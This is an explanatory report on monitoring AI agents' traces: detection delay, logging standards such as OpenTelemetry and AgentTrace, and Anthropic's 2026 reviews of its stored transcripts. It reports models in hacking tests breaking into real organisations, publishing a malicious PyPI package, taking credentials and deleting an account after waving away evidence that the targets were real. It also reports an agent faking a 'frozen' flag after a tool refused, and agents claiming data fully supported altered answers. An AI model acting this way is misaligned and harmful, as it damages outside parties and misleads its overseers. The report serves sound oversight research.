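# Observing AI agents' plans and actions, and how early harm is detected

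## What can be seen of an agent's run, and how detection delay is measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a web browser or a database. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent can delete files or send emails itself. Companies that build and deploy agents therefore record what the agents do and run monitors over the records. A monitor is a rule, a classifier or a second language model that reads the record and flags suspected harm. The need is recent, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found that 24 had come out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

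A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to end. Its trace is the stored record of prompts, reasoning, tool calls, results and times. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a run, and people may not notice a harmful one until long afterwards. Researchers in network security have long measured the mean time to detection alongside the share of intrusions detected, but tests of agent safety have mostly left time out. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier benchmarks give one verdict, safe or unsafe, on a completed run, so a monitor that flags the run at step 8 gets the same credit as one that flags it at step 48.

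### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, the software around the model assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, the current folder and the user's request. The model's response contains some written reasoning (text that a model produces before it acts or answers, also called its chain of thought) and a request for a tool call, here a shell command that prints the README. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool call. The main product is the changed files, but the message may be a single sentence announcing the new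 diagram, and a user who reads only that message knows very little about how the files changed.

An observer could look at this run in several places. Codex has a built-in planning tool that lets the model write and revise a list of steps, which a reviewer could check before the work begins. But the model calls this tool as it calls any other, and a run can also go ahead with the plan scattered through the written reasoning or with no written plan at all. The written reasoning may contain an intention before the model acts on it, though *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper on this kind of oversight, cautions that the reasoning does not represent the model's full computation.

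Tool calls are firmer evidence, since the trace can hold the exact command and output, but they show only what the agent requested and what came back. A script that the agent starts may change other files or open connections that don't appear in its output. Those effects appear only in the affected systems' logs and in network traffic, if they are recorded at all. Codex's sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run, covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The last layer is the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. A trained classifier can use them to estimate risk without relying on what the model writes.

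The growing prompt also serves as a temporary record of the run. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. Keeping the whole history requires a separate log, which can use a standard format such as OpenTelemetry.

### Who can see which layer

Access depends mostly on who runs the model and who owns the machines. The table assumes that the model's developer also hosts it, except where it mentions open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The roles can overlap. For example, a programmer who runs Codex on a laptop is both user and deployer.

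| Layer | Model developer | Deploying company | User | Affected third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | Yes | Yes | If the product displays it | No |
| Written reasoning | Full text | Summary or nothing; full text with an open-weight model | At most what the deployer gets | No |
| Tool calls and results | Yes, through the prompt | Yes | In some products | Only requests that reach its systems |
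| Effects on outside systems | Only through tool results | On its own systems | On their own files and accounts | On its own systems |
| Network traffic | Only from tools it runs | From machines it controls | From their own device | Incoming requests |
| Internal activations | Yes | Only with an open-weight model | No | No |

Developers and customers differ most in how much of a model's written reasoning they can see. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current guide for programmers who use Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return an empty text field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. According to OpenAI's current guide, customers of its hosted models can see how many reasoning tokens (fragments of text) a response used,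 but not the text itself. In the June 2026 version of that guide, *Reasoning models*, a summary was available to customers who asked for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes summaries of the model's "raw thoughts", and the newer Japanese documentation, *Gemini の思考*, warns programmers to expect some thought blocks without a summary.

A company that runs a downloadable, open-weight model can read the whole chain of thought, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains for gpt-oss. With a hosted model, the customer's own monitor can use only the agent's actions and, at best, a summary of its reasoning, and only the developer can check the full text. The developer may not keep that text, though. For customers who have opted out of data retention, Bolin writes, OpenAI stores a decryption key but not the data, so the reasoning can be used during the run,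 but OpenAI has no record of it to search afterwards.

Users see even less, and how much they see varies by product. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces with visible reasoning in 10 of the 30 agents they reviewed, and summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces in another 6. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. These counts come from public documentation, not tests, so some products may offer more than their makers describe.

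A third party, such as the operator of a website that an agent visits, sees requests arrive and may see the damage, but often cannot tell that an agent was responsible. In the same survey, only 7 of the 30 agents had published stable identifiers and address ranges, while 6 presented themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify their origin.

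### Five moments

Five moments define the timing of a case. The *first recorded sign* is the earliest entry in any record that could have led an attentive reader to suspect harm. The *first harmful action* is the first step that does damage or exceeds the agent's authority. The *first flag* comes when a monitor or a person marks the run as suspect. *Recognition* comes when someone able to act understands what is wrong. The *stop* comes when that person, or an automatic control, ends the harmful activity. The order can vary, since a flag may come before the harmful action, and sometimes the damage itself is the first recorded sign.

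Detection delay and lead time follow from these by subtraction:

detection delay = time of the first flag that someone or something acts on − time of the first harmful action

lead time = time of the first harmful action − time of that flag, if the flag comes first

Both can also be measured in steps instead of minutes. The delay ends only when a flag leads to action, so a flag that everyone ignores does not end it. Even a prompt flag may not lead to a prompt stop, because recognition and response take time. For any monitor that works from the record of the run, the lead time can be no longer than the interval from the first recorded sign to the first harmful action.

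Researchers measure detection delay from different starting points. Felicia and colleagues count from the first "rogue" step, where the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the first step whose proposed action would lead to a concrete hazardous outcome if carried out. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three steps in each unsafe run: where the risk first becomes observable, where the agent breaks the policy, and the last point at which intervention still prevents the harm. The third can come after the second. For example, an agent that copies personal records into the wrong folder has broken a rule, but intervention can still keep the records from reaching an outsider.

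The choice affects how a benchmark treats early flags. Felicia and colleagues give no credit for a flag before the first rogue step because, they argue, the agent was still doing legitimate work. Lin and colleagues count intervention before the first hazardous action as a success, and report it in 96.3% of unsafe runs with slowly building risk. The first mark in *StepSafe* partly reconciles these approaches by separating lucky guesses, made before any risk was observable, from flags raised between the first sign and the harm, which give real lead time. A case in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) is harder to judge. A patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and a classifier on the model's activations exceeds its alarm threshold at the request, before the agent has done anything. That agent went on to reprogram the implant, but another might have correctly declined,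 and an automatic stop at the request would have prevented it from doing so.

A long delay can have several causes, which need different fixes. Sometimes nobody recorded the relevant event. A company that left Claude's reasoning display on its default setting has no reasoning text to search after an incident, and its first evidence may be a complaint from outside. In other cases more logging would not help, because the trace is complete but nobody reads it, or a monitor reads it only after the run has ended.

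The person or model reading the trace can also miss a sign of harm. In the implant case, AgentDoG-4B, a model trained to judge agent runs, gave scores that jumped between 1.00 and 0.02 on neighbouring parts of the trace and ended at 0.00, after the agent had reprogrammed the implant. Finally, an alert may go unanswered because nobody is on duty, staff have stopped trusting the alerts, or they have no good way to intervene. Staufer and colleagues found 4 autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms where the only option is to stop every agent at once.

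### Recall and false positives

Staff's trust in a monitor depends on its recall, which is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. The chance that an alert is genuine depends on both rates and on how common harm is.

One monitor that Felicia and colleagues tested consisted of 847 text-matching rules. Another used GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, to judge each step in context. The rules had a recall of 86.1% and a false positive rate of 77.8%, compared with 95.4% and 5.6% for the language model. In the larger *StepShield* test set, 8.1% of runs are harmful. At that rate, the language model would flag about 77 harmful runs and 51 harmless ones in every 1,000, so 60% of its alerts would be correct. The rules would flag about 70 harmful runs and 715 harmless ones, so 91% of their alerts would be false. If only one run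 in a thousand were harmful, less than 2% of the language model's alerts would be correct.

The two monitors also differ in timing. Among the harmful runs that each one flagged, the language model raised 89% of its flags at the first rogue step or within three steps after it. The figure for the rules was 23%, no better than the 24% expected from choosing a step at random, because most of their alerts were on harmless earlier code. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure timing, so a monitor that flags every harmful run at the first harmful step scores the same as one that flags every harmful run at the last. The runs in *StepShield* are short, about 13 steps on average, and language models generated them from templates of real incidents, so the exact figures may not carry over to long runs in deployment.

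### A worked example

Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine on its own. Suppose the agent does this during a 120-minute run, acting every 20 seconds (360 actions in all), and creates the link at minute 15. Suppose also that an offline monitor, which reads traces after the agent has acted, finishes its review within 30 minutes of the end of the run. IT Brief Australia reported the same limit for OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents. The times for the file move, recognition and stop are also assumptions.

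| Moment | Event | Minute | Minutes after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recorded sign | Agent moves the file | 13 | −2 |
| First harmful action | Agent creates the public link | 15 | 0 |
| First flag | Offline monitor flags the trace | 150 at the latest | 135 |
| Recognition | An engineer understands the alert | 160 | 145 |
| Stop | The engineer revokes the link and the agent's access | 165 | 150 |

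The detection delay can reach 135 minutes. The agent takes 315 more actions before its run ends. If it then starts another task immediately and works at the same pace, it takes another 90 before the flag, for a total of 405. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the run to finish, so even an instantaneous review when the run ends at minute 120 would be 105 minutes late. A monitor that read the unfinished trace every five minutes would be at most five minutes and 15 actions behind, plus the time it takes to read.

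A runtime check evaluates each proposed action before the agent carries it out and can hold or block it. Here it could have prevented the public link from being created. To detect the danger, it would probably have needed access to the earlier file move as well as the link command. It would also have had to evaluate all 360 actions. With a false positive rate of 1% per harmless action, it would wrongly interrupt a run of this length three or four times.

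### Reversible and irreversible harm

The 135 minutes matter more if nobody can undo the harm. The engineer can revoke the link, but if a stranger downloaded the file at minute 40, nobody can take that copy back.

For reversible harm, a flag is useful as long as it comes while repair is still possible and reasonably easy. If an agent makes a bad edit to a file with a saved earlier version, a review that evening may be soon enough, although repair gets harder as the agent builds later work on the mistake. When the harm is irreversible, such as sending an email or disclosing a password, a flag after the act is too late to prevent it, whether it comes one step or two hours later, though the earlier flag may still prevent the next such act. Preventing the first irreversible harm requires lead time or a check at the moment of action.

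A monitor need not block an agent at the first sign of risk. Gu and colleagues train theirs with scores that change as harm approaches. Before any sign of risk, the monitor scores only for letting the agent continue. Between the first sign and the violation, asking a clarifying question scores highest and stopping the agent scores half as much, except at the last preventable step, where only stopping it scores at all. But a question helps only if there is time to answer it. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which tests a method for predicting violations, reports 3.7 steps of early warning. At one action every 20 seconds, that is 74 seconds, which is plenty for software to pause the agent but not much for an engineer who is not already watching.

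## Trace logging: OpenTelemetry and AgentTrace

The monitor in the public-link example had a complete record. Real traces are often less complete, because the company that deploys an agent decides which events to record and how much of their content to keep. A common format for these records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing. Engineers have long used this kind of tracing to find slow or failing parts of large websites, and many of OpenTelemetry's default settings still suit that purpose better than safety monitoring.

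### How a run becomes a tree

A span records one timed operation, such as a single model call, and links to the operation that started it. These links connect the spans into a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates this with Copilot, a coding assistant in the VS Code editor. A question to Copilot produces a top-level span named `invoke_agent`, with a `chat` span beneath it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. If the agent takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, an engineer can check the tree to see whether the model, a slow tool or a series of retries took up the time.

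The field names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and, for model and tool calls, from its companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Most of the names begin with `gen_ai`, short for generative AI.

| Span | Main fields | Fields that a developer must switch on |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` (one call to an agent) | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID | Messages |
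| `chat` (one model call) | Model name; tokens in and out; why the model stopped | Instructions; full input and output messages |
| `execute_tool` (one tool call) | Tool's name and type; call ID; type of error, if any | Arguments; result |

Most of what a safety monitor needs is in the right-hand column. By default, when an agent deletes a folder, the trace contains the name of the deletion tool, how long it took and any error, but not which folder the agent deleted, so deleting temporary files would look the same as deleting customer records.

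OpenTelemetry's field list, *Gen AI*, has a field for the number of reasoning tokens but none specifically for the reasoning text. Any reasoning text that the model's developer releases has to go into the optional message fields. In April 2026, Krishnachaitanyakc proposed a separate `plan` span in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, because an engineer looking at an agent's first `chat` span can't tell whether the model was planning, reasoning or already trying to answer. If the final answer is wrong, this makes it hard to tell whether the plan was bad or a tool caused a good plan to fail. Under the proposal, software should create the span only if the agent framework has an explicit planning step, so an agent whose plan is scattered through its reasoning would not get one. The proposal also adds no field for the plan's text.

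Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions included the planning operation by August. But the names in the conventions are not final. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. Changes to the names can quietly disable a monitor. For example, OpenTelemetry has retired the field `gen_ai.prompt`, so a rule that searches it for suspicious instructions would keep running but would find nothing in records from newer software and raise no alerts.

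### AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a way to record an agent's reasoning alongside its actions. Its Python package sorts events into three groups, called surfaces. The operational surface covers the agent program's own method calls, with their arguments, results and durations. The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the model, including prompts, answers, plans and any reasoning text. The contextual surface covers the agent's interactions with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries.

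They write the logging process as a function:

L(S : E : C) → R

Here S is the surface, E is the content of the event, C is its metadata and R is the resulting record. Every record has the same outer fields: a unique ID, the surface, a trace ID, a span ID, a precise timestamp and a body whose layout depends on the surface. The package checks each record against this schema when writing it.

To collect the records, AgentTrace places a wrapper around each of the agent's public methods. When the agent calls a method, the wrapper:

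1. assigns a span ID under the trace ID that the whole run shares
2. writes a "start" event with a summary of the arguments
3. runs the original method
4. looks for a marked-off reasoning passage in what the method returns, and logs any such passage as a cognitive event
5. writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" event if the method failed.

An investigator who finds a harmful database command can look up its trace ID, sort the records by time and read the last reasoning before the command. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the reasoning as "causally linked" to the action, but the records show only that both belong to the same run, which operation contained which, and which came first. No field identifies the passage of reasoning behind an action, and the action may have depended on factors missing from the written reasoning.

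AlSayyad and colleagues propose a design and report no experiment, so they did not test whether people or monitors find harm sooner with all three surfaces than with one. They describe the overhead as minimal because a successful call usually produces two events and the software exports events in batches, but they give no measurements. The design also has gaps that matter for safety. If the model's developer withholds the reasoning, as section 1 described for most hosted models, the cognitive surface has only prompts and answers. The package stores summaries of arguments, and a summary might leave out a file's location. It lists file systems under the contextual surface, but its automatic recording covers web, database and cache libraries, so a developer would probably have to add logging for file deletions by hand.

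### One deletion, recorded twice

Suppose a company asks an agent to free 50 GB on a shared drive. The following invented trace contains only tool calls, with recording of their arguments and results turned on. Times are in minutes and seconds from the start of the run.

```
invoke_agent cleanup_agent                       0:00–0:25
├── execute_tool disk_usage     /shared          0:05  archive largest, 61 GB
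├── execute_tool last_opened    /shared/archive  0:12  14 months ago
└── execute_tool delete_folder  /shared/archive  0:20  deleted
```

The second trace is of the same run, with the plan and reasoning included.

```
invoke_agent cleanup_agent                       0:00–0:25
├── plan                                         0:00–0:05
│     "Find the largest folders. Delete any that nobody
│      has opened for a year. Report the space freed."
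├── execute_tool disk_usage     /shared          0:05  archive largest, 61 GB
├── chat                                         0:07–0:12
│     "Archive is the largest. Check when it was last opened."
├── execute_tool last_opened    /shared/archive  0:12  14 months ago
├── chat                                         0:14–0:20
│     "Over a year, so it qualifies. I found no backup,
│      but the request was to free space."
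├── execute_tool delete_folder  /shared/archive  0:20  deleted
└── chat                                         0:22–0:25
      "I freed 61 GB."
```

In the first trace, any careful cleanup would include the two calls before the deletion, so the first recorded sign of harm is the deletion itself. The second trace has a sign at 0:05, when the agent finishes its plan to delete whatever nobody has opened for a year. That rule will delete archives, which people seldom open but often need to keep. The sign at 0:05 gives a lead time of up to 15 seconds.

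The remark about the missing backup is more alarming, but it gives no lead time because it is in the same response as the request to delete the folder. Only a check that holds the deletion while it reads the response could use the remark. A monitor that reads exported logs would probably have less than the 15 seconds, since tracing software usually exports a span only after the operation ends, and often waits to send several together.

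The fuller trace also helps after harm has occurred. With only the first trace, an engineer can't tell whether the agent confused two folders or followed a bad rule. The second trace shows the rule, so the engineer can search for it in other runs and check which other folders the rule would have affected.

### Where tracing tools sit

Which of these records a company gets depends partly on where its tracing tool sits. Some agents export their own data. According to OpenTelemetry, Copilot produces full traces, Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code exports the same, with traces in beta. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* distinguishes agent frameworks with built-in tracing from those that rely on outside tools. General monitoring platforms can display the same spans alongside a company's other systems, and Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* describes a timeline view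 for agent sessions. A gateway sits between the agent and the model's developer and records the requests that pass through it. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which makes a gateway, notes that gateways miss planning and tool work that stay on the agent's own machine. In the deletion example, a gateway would record the model's request to delete the folder, but would not show that the deletion had happened until the agent sent the result back to the model. Other tools work at the level of the operating system. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of one that traces running Linux programs without changes to their code. Such tools can catch effects that a tool call's output omits, such as a connection that a script opens. But AlSayyad and colleagues point out that these tools record little about what the agent was trying to do.

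### What to keep

Recording everything can take a lot of space. The field for input messages holds the chat history sent to the model, and an agent resends that history at every step. Suppose each of 360 steps adds 2 kilobytes of text. The finished history takes up 720 kilobytes if it is stored once, but about 130 megabytes, or 180 times as much, if every `chat` span has its own copy of the history so far. Shortening the history during the run, as Codex does, or storing each message once and referring back to it would reduce this.

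Many companies save space by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. A tenth of the traces is usually enough to find a slow tool, but not to find rare harm. If an agent does damage in five runs and the company keeps one trace in ten at random, it has a 41% chance of keeping a trace of at least one of those runs.

Choosing traces more cleverly is difficult. Software that decides at the start of a tool call can't take the result into account. Software that decides after the run can prioritize traces with errors, but the deletion of the archive returned no error and appeared in the trace as a quick, successful call.

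Privacy is the other reason to leave content out. Prompts, tool arguments and results may contain medical details, passwords or customers' messages, and a trace store that copies them all becomes a target for attackers. OpenTelemetry describes three options: record no content, which is the default; put it on the spans, which suits testing before release; or keep it in separate storage and put only references on the spans. It recommends separate storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, since a company can then give engineers access to timings but not to customers' messages. It also recommends uploading content to separate storage even when sampling discards the span. The text can then survive without its span, but an investigator may have trouble finding it because the project hasn't yet documented a common way to record the references.

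Wang advises companies to decide what to filter, how long to keep it and who may read it before they start logging content. Filtering can remove evidence along with private data, and how much evidence is lost depends on the harm. The folder's path would be enough to show that the archive was deleted, so the company could safely leave out the contents of the files. But if an agent emails a customer's records to the wrong person, the contents of the email are the evidence.

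### Logs that an agent can alter

An agent with shell access may be able to edit the files that record its own work. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which presents a system for scientific agents, describes runs that ended as "completed" although the agent had never properly frozen the manuscript (locked the final version). In some of these runs, the freezing tool had rejected the request, and the agent had changed a metadata flag to mark the manuscript as frozen. Anyone who checked only the flag would have concluded that the tool had frozen the manuscript. The paper's remedy is to restrict what the model can write, rather than prompting it to keep honest records.

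AgentTrace's log files are append-only, meaning the logger never rewrites old lines. But the paper doesn't describe any permissions or signatures that would stop other programs on the same machine, including any the agent starts, from editing the files. Quickly copying the logs to a machine where the agent has no write access is safer, although the agent could still interfere with events before they are copied.

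Missing records are a problem too. AgentTrace never lets a logging failure stop the agent, which is convenient for users but means the agent can keep working unrecorded. As OpenTelemetry said in a November post, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A company can look for gaps by comparing two independent records, such as a gateway's log of the tool calls the model requested and the `execute_tool` spans from the agent's machine.

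Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. After a postponement in July 2026, the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems embedded in products, it takes effect on 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

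### Reading the trace

Once someone knows a run went wrong, a good trace makes the cause much easier to find. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes tests of agents that answer business questions from company data. The testers record each question, tool call, database query, result, error and final answer. If an answer is wrong, they can tell whether the agent misunderstood the question, chose the wrong data, wrote a faulty query or misread a correct result. They check for failed logins and similar faults first, so they don't blame the agent for a broken test environment.

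Problems that nobody has reported are harder to find, because reasoning traces are usually too long for people to review, as *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined what people miss when they judge a run only by its result. They ran scientific agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, ranging from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in a chemical sample. The agents used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b), each with two versions of the surrounding software.

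To analyse the traces, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step by its role, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or updating a belief. The model then linked the steps that depended on one another, which let the researchers search for patterns. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. In 53% it made a claim it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. An agent can do all of these and still give a correct final answer, and the researchers conclude that evaluating outcomes cannot detect such failures.

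The 68% rate is evidence that outcomes leave a lot out, but ignored results would be a poor basis for alerts. A monitor that flagged every case would flag most runs, and ignoring a result often didn't harm the answer. Agents ignored results in 82% of runs on tasks with a well-defined procedure, where the best agents came close to full marks on the easier versions, and in 60% of runs on tasks that required testing hypotheses. One of the tested models also produced the labels, and all three tested models are now well behind the best.

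*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) reports a more direct test with newer models. The researchers altered the data to point to a different answer, and agents often ignored the change. On a set of gene tasks, the same agents followed the altered data once the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, which suggests that the agents had been relying on what they already associated with the names.

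A language model that graded condensed versions of the analyses against the original answers did not catch the problem. A run that followed the altered data had only a 0.12 probability of outscoring one that ignored them. The agents' own reports, which the grading did not take into account, were more informative. In 84% of the runs that followed the altered data, the agent claimed that the data fully supported its answer, compared with 13% of the runs that kept the original answer.

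An automated reader can also apply its rule correctly and still give a misleading account of the trace, as *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found in an audit of detectors on arithmetic and chemistry tasks. In the deletion example, a detector with a rule against deleting anything outside the shared drive would correctly report no violation, even though the archive had been deleted.

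A fuller trace shortens the investigation, but it shortens the detection delay only if a person or a monitor reads it in time. Staff who review the day's traces in the evening may understand the mistake within minutes, but the agent will have deleted the archive hours earlier. A monitor could use the 15 seconds of warning in the plan only if it read the plan as soon as the agent wrote it and was able to pause the agent. Anthropic had stored the transcripts of its agents' runs, but found some of the harm in them only weeks or months later.

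## Anthropic's 2026 transcript reviews: harm found weeks or months later

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts and found that, during tests, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems and sent a false tip to the police. The transcripts (Anthropic's word for traces) included the models' full written reasoning. One break-in had happened at least six months before Anthropic found it.

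### The July review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns capture-the-flag challenges, which test how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards that normally block hacking, to learn what the model can do. Irregular, an outside company, built the tests that went wrong. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

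On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review covered 141,006 runs, and by 24 July Anthropic had identified three incidents in six of them:

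- In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its fictional target and found a real company with almost the same name. It broke in, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

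Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. At first it could reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. It published its report on 30 July, six days after finding the incidents. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undetected for 12 to 16 weeks. The search took about a day, so nearly all of that delay came before the search began.

### The package that PyPI removed

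PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package in less than an hour, according to Anthropic's corrected figure. PyPI had the package and the account that uploaded it, while Anthropic also had the prompt, the model's reasoning and the rest of its actions. However, PyPI was checking new packages as they arrived, and nobody was checking the transcript.

Even an hour was too long to prevent harm, because 15 outside systems had already installed the package and run its code. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

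The removal also did not stop the agent, Mythos 5, which was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. PyPI had flagged the removed package, but the flag did not lead anyone to the run, which Anthropic discovered only in its July review.

### Doubts in the written reasoning

Mythos 5's transcript contained signs of trouble long before the model published the package. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, lists the main events by action number.

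| Action | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials it found during the task |
| 60–69 | Decided to upload a malicious package |
| 81–82 | Considered whether PyPI was real and decided it was simulated |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers in order to open a PyPI account |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and, briefly, for money to pay for one |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which real machines installed |
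| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them against a real company |
| 1685–1881 | Worked on another malicious package |

At action 81, after encountering PyPI's bot protection, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it dropped this concern because it didn't recognise the genuine certificate authorities securing its connections, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

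The model published the package more than 1,300 actions after this exchange. Each of the incident runs took about 10 to 34 hours, so at an even pace at least seven hours would have passed in between. That would have given an engineer plenty of time to read the passage, check the network connection and end the test. The first harmful action arguably came earlier, when the model tried to use credentials for payment processors while looking for money, but that search still began more than 200 actions after the model expressed its doubts.

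Opus 4.7 gave much less warning. In the transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at about action 1816. At action 1820, when it was already attacking the company's site, its reasoning described the target as a real website. It started downloading users' email addresses at action 1841 and deleted a user's account at about action 1911. The July report had not mentioned the deletion. If the actions were evenly spaced in time, a monitor would have had at least six minutes to prevent the download and 26 to prevent the deletion. A review at the end of the run would have been too late to prevent either.

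### What Anthropic had monitored

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains why nobody read these passages at the time. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including some in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had spent the spring strengthening its security and was already running an offline monitor over its employees' coding agents. In that work, it overlooked evaluations, especially those built by outside companies. Anthropic had acknowledged in July that a test can look low-risk when every target is fictional.

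Harm occurred in about one run in 23,500, so sampling was unlikely to find it. Checking every run would have produced about 141 false alerts, even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Staff would have needed a quick way to sort them, such as checking whether the test machine had contacted any outside address. Anthropic lists network logs among the records that it and Irregular could have reviewed more thoroughly.

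Reviewers can also dismiss alerts that are correct. In a separate effort to find flawed training tasks, Anthropic discovered that staff had sometimes rejected the monitors' flags as false positives, which kept faulty tasks in use longer than necessary. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. For evaluations, it has built a classifier that can block an escape attempt before the tool call runs.

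### A fourth incident from January

The July review also missed an incident. Anthropic had many transcripts to review and wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which a model directs its own search. This search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents.

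One of the overlooked transcripts, from January 2026, recorded a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target an internet address that conflicted with another machine's. It realised it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software made the command fail. It then looked for other ways to reach the target, found a route to the internet and got into an outside party's machine. There it gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's personal information. It tried to give up seven more times, but the run ended only when it had used its full token allowance.

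The first failed attempt to abort came before the break-in. An alert on it would have been useful even if the engineer who received it didn't know the internet was real, because a test that can't be completed or ended is worth stopping. A simple rule could have raised that alert without interpreting the model's reasoning. That was little help anyway, since the model mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of the passages of its reasoning.

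After this discovery, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. These included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training tasks, and logs from subagents (agents that other agents start). The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about break-ins over the internet but less so about other kinds of harm, because the first stage might have missed an agent that deleted files on an internal system without showing signs of internet access.

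### The revised explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faults in the tests and how they were run. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed that everything they could reach was part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, both for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. It also regretted having relied only on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

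One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise that the evidence was real. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results were likely to have come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three places.

The researchers then reran the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. At action 67, just before it committed to uploading the package, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that this might be so from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time in both conditions. When the researchers used a line in the tool output to tell it outright that the host was live on the public internet,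 it always abandoned the original upload route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. Reruns are limited evidence, because a model that starts partway through a transcript may simply continue the behaviour already in it.

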